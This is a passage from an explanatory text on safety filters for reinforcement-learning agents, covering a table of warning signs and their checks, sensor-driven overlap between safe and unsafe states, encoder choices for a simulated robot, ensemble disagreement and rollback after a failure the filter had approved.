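| Failure long after the last doubtful approval | Discounting hid a distant failure | Whether a discount factor closer to 1 lowers the score of that approval |
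| Failure after the backup took over | The warning came too late, or the backup is weak | Whether any controller can recover from the state at the handover |
| Allowed set shrinks without new failures | Confidence thresholds are rising on a schedule, or wrong exclusions are spreading | Whether the filter now refuses actions that recently succeeded |
| Allowed set shrinks sharply after a crash | The estimate spreads the crash to viable neighbours, or the sensors can't tell safe and unsafe states apart | Whether a shorter length scale or a better sensor restores the lost actions |
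| One ensemble member disagrees with the rest | That member trained badly, or it alone has detected a danger | Its past overestimates compared with those of the others |
| All members disagree with one another | There is little data for this state | How many recorded transitions are nearby |

The set of allowed actions can be correct to shrink. An optimistic learner should exclude more actions as it discovers dangers, and a ship with a weakening engine has fewer viable actions. Shrinkage is a warning sign when the filter blocks actions that are still viable.

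More data won't help if the sensors are the cause. Mootz and colleagues group similar observations and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every unsafe transition in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe ones. Suppose the spaceship can't distinguish height 2 from height 3. Low thrust and switching the engine off are both safe at height 2 and fatal at height 3, so the filter has to refuse them at both heights. It loses two of the seven viable pairs, an overlap of 29% if each pair appears once in the data.

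In a simulated task with camera images, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of encoding what the robot sees. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on wrong approvals for all three, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a good reason for caution, but agreement is only weak evidence of safety because the members can all make the same mistake. A failure after the filter has given approval is the most serious sign because it is direct evidence that the filter was wrong. After such a failure, the engineer should return control to the last version that passed its test, or to a trusted fallback, and add the failure to the record before testing again.
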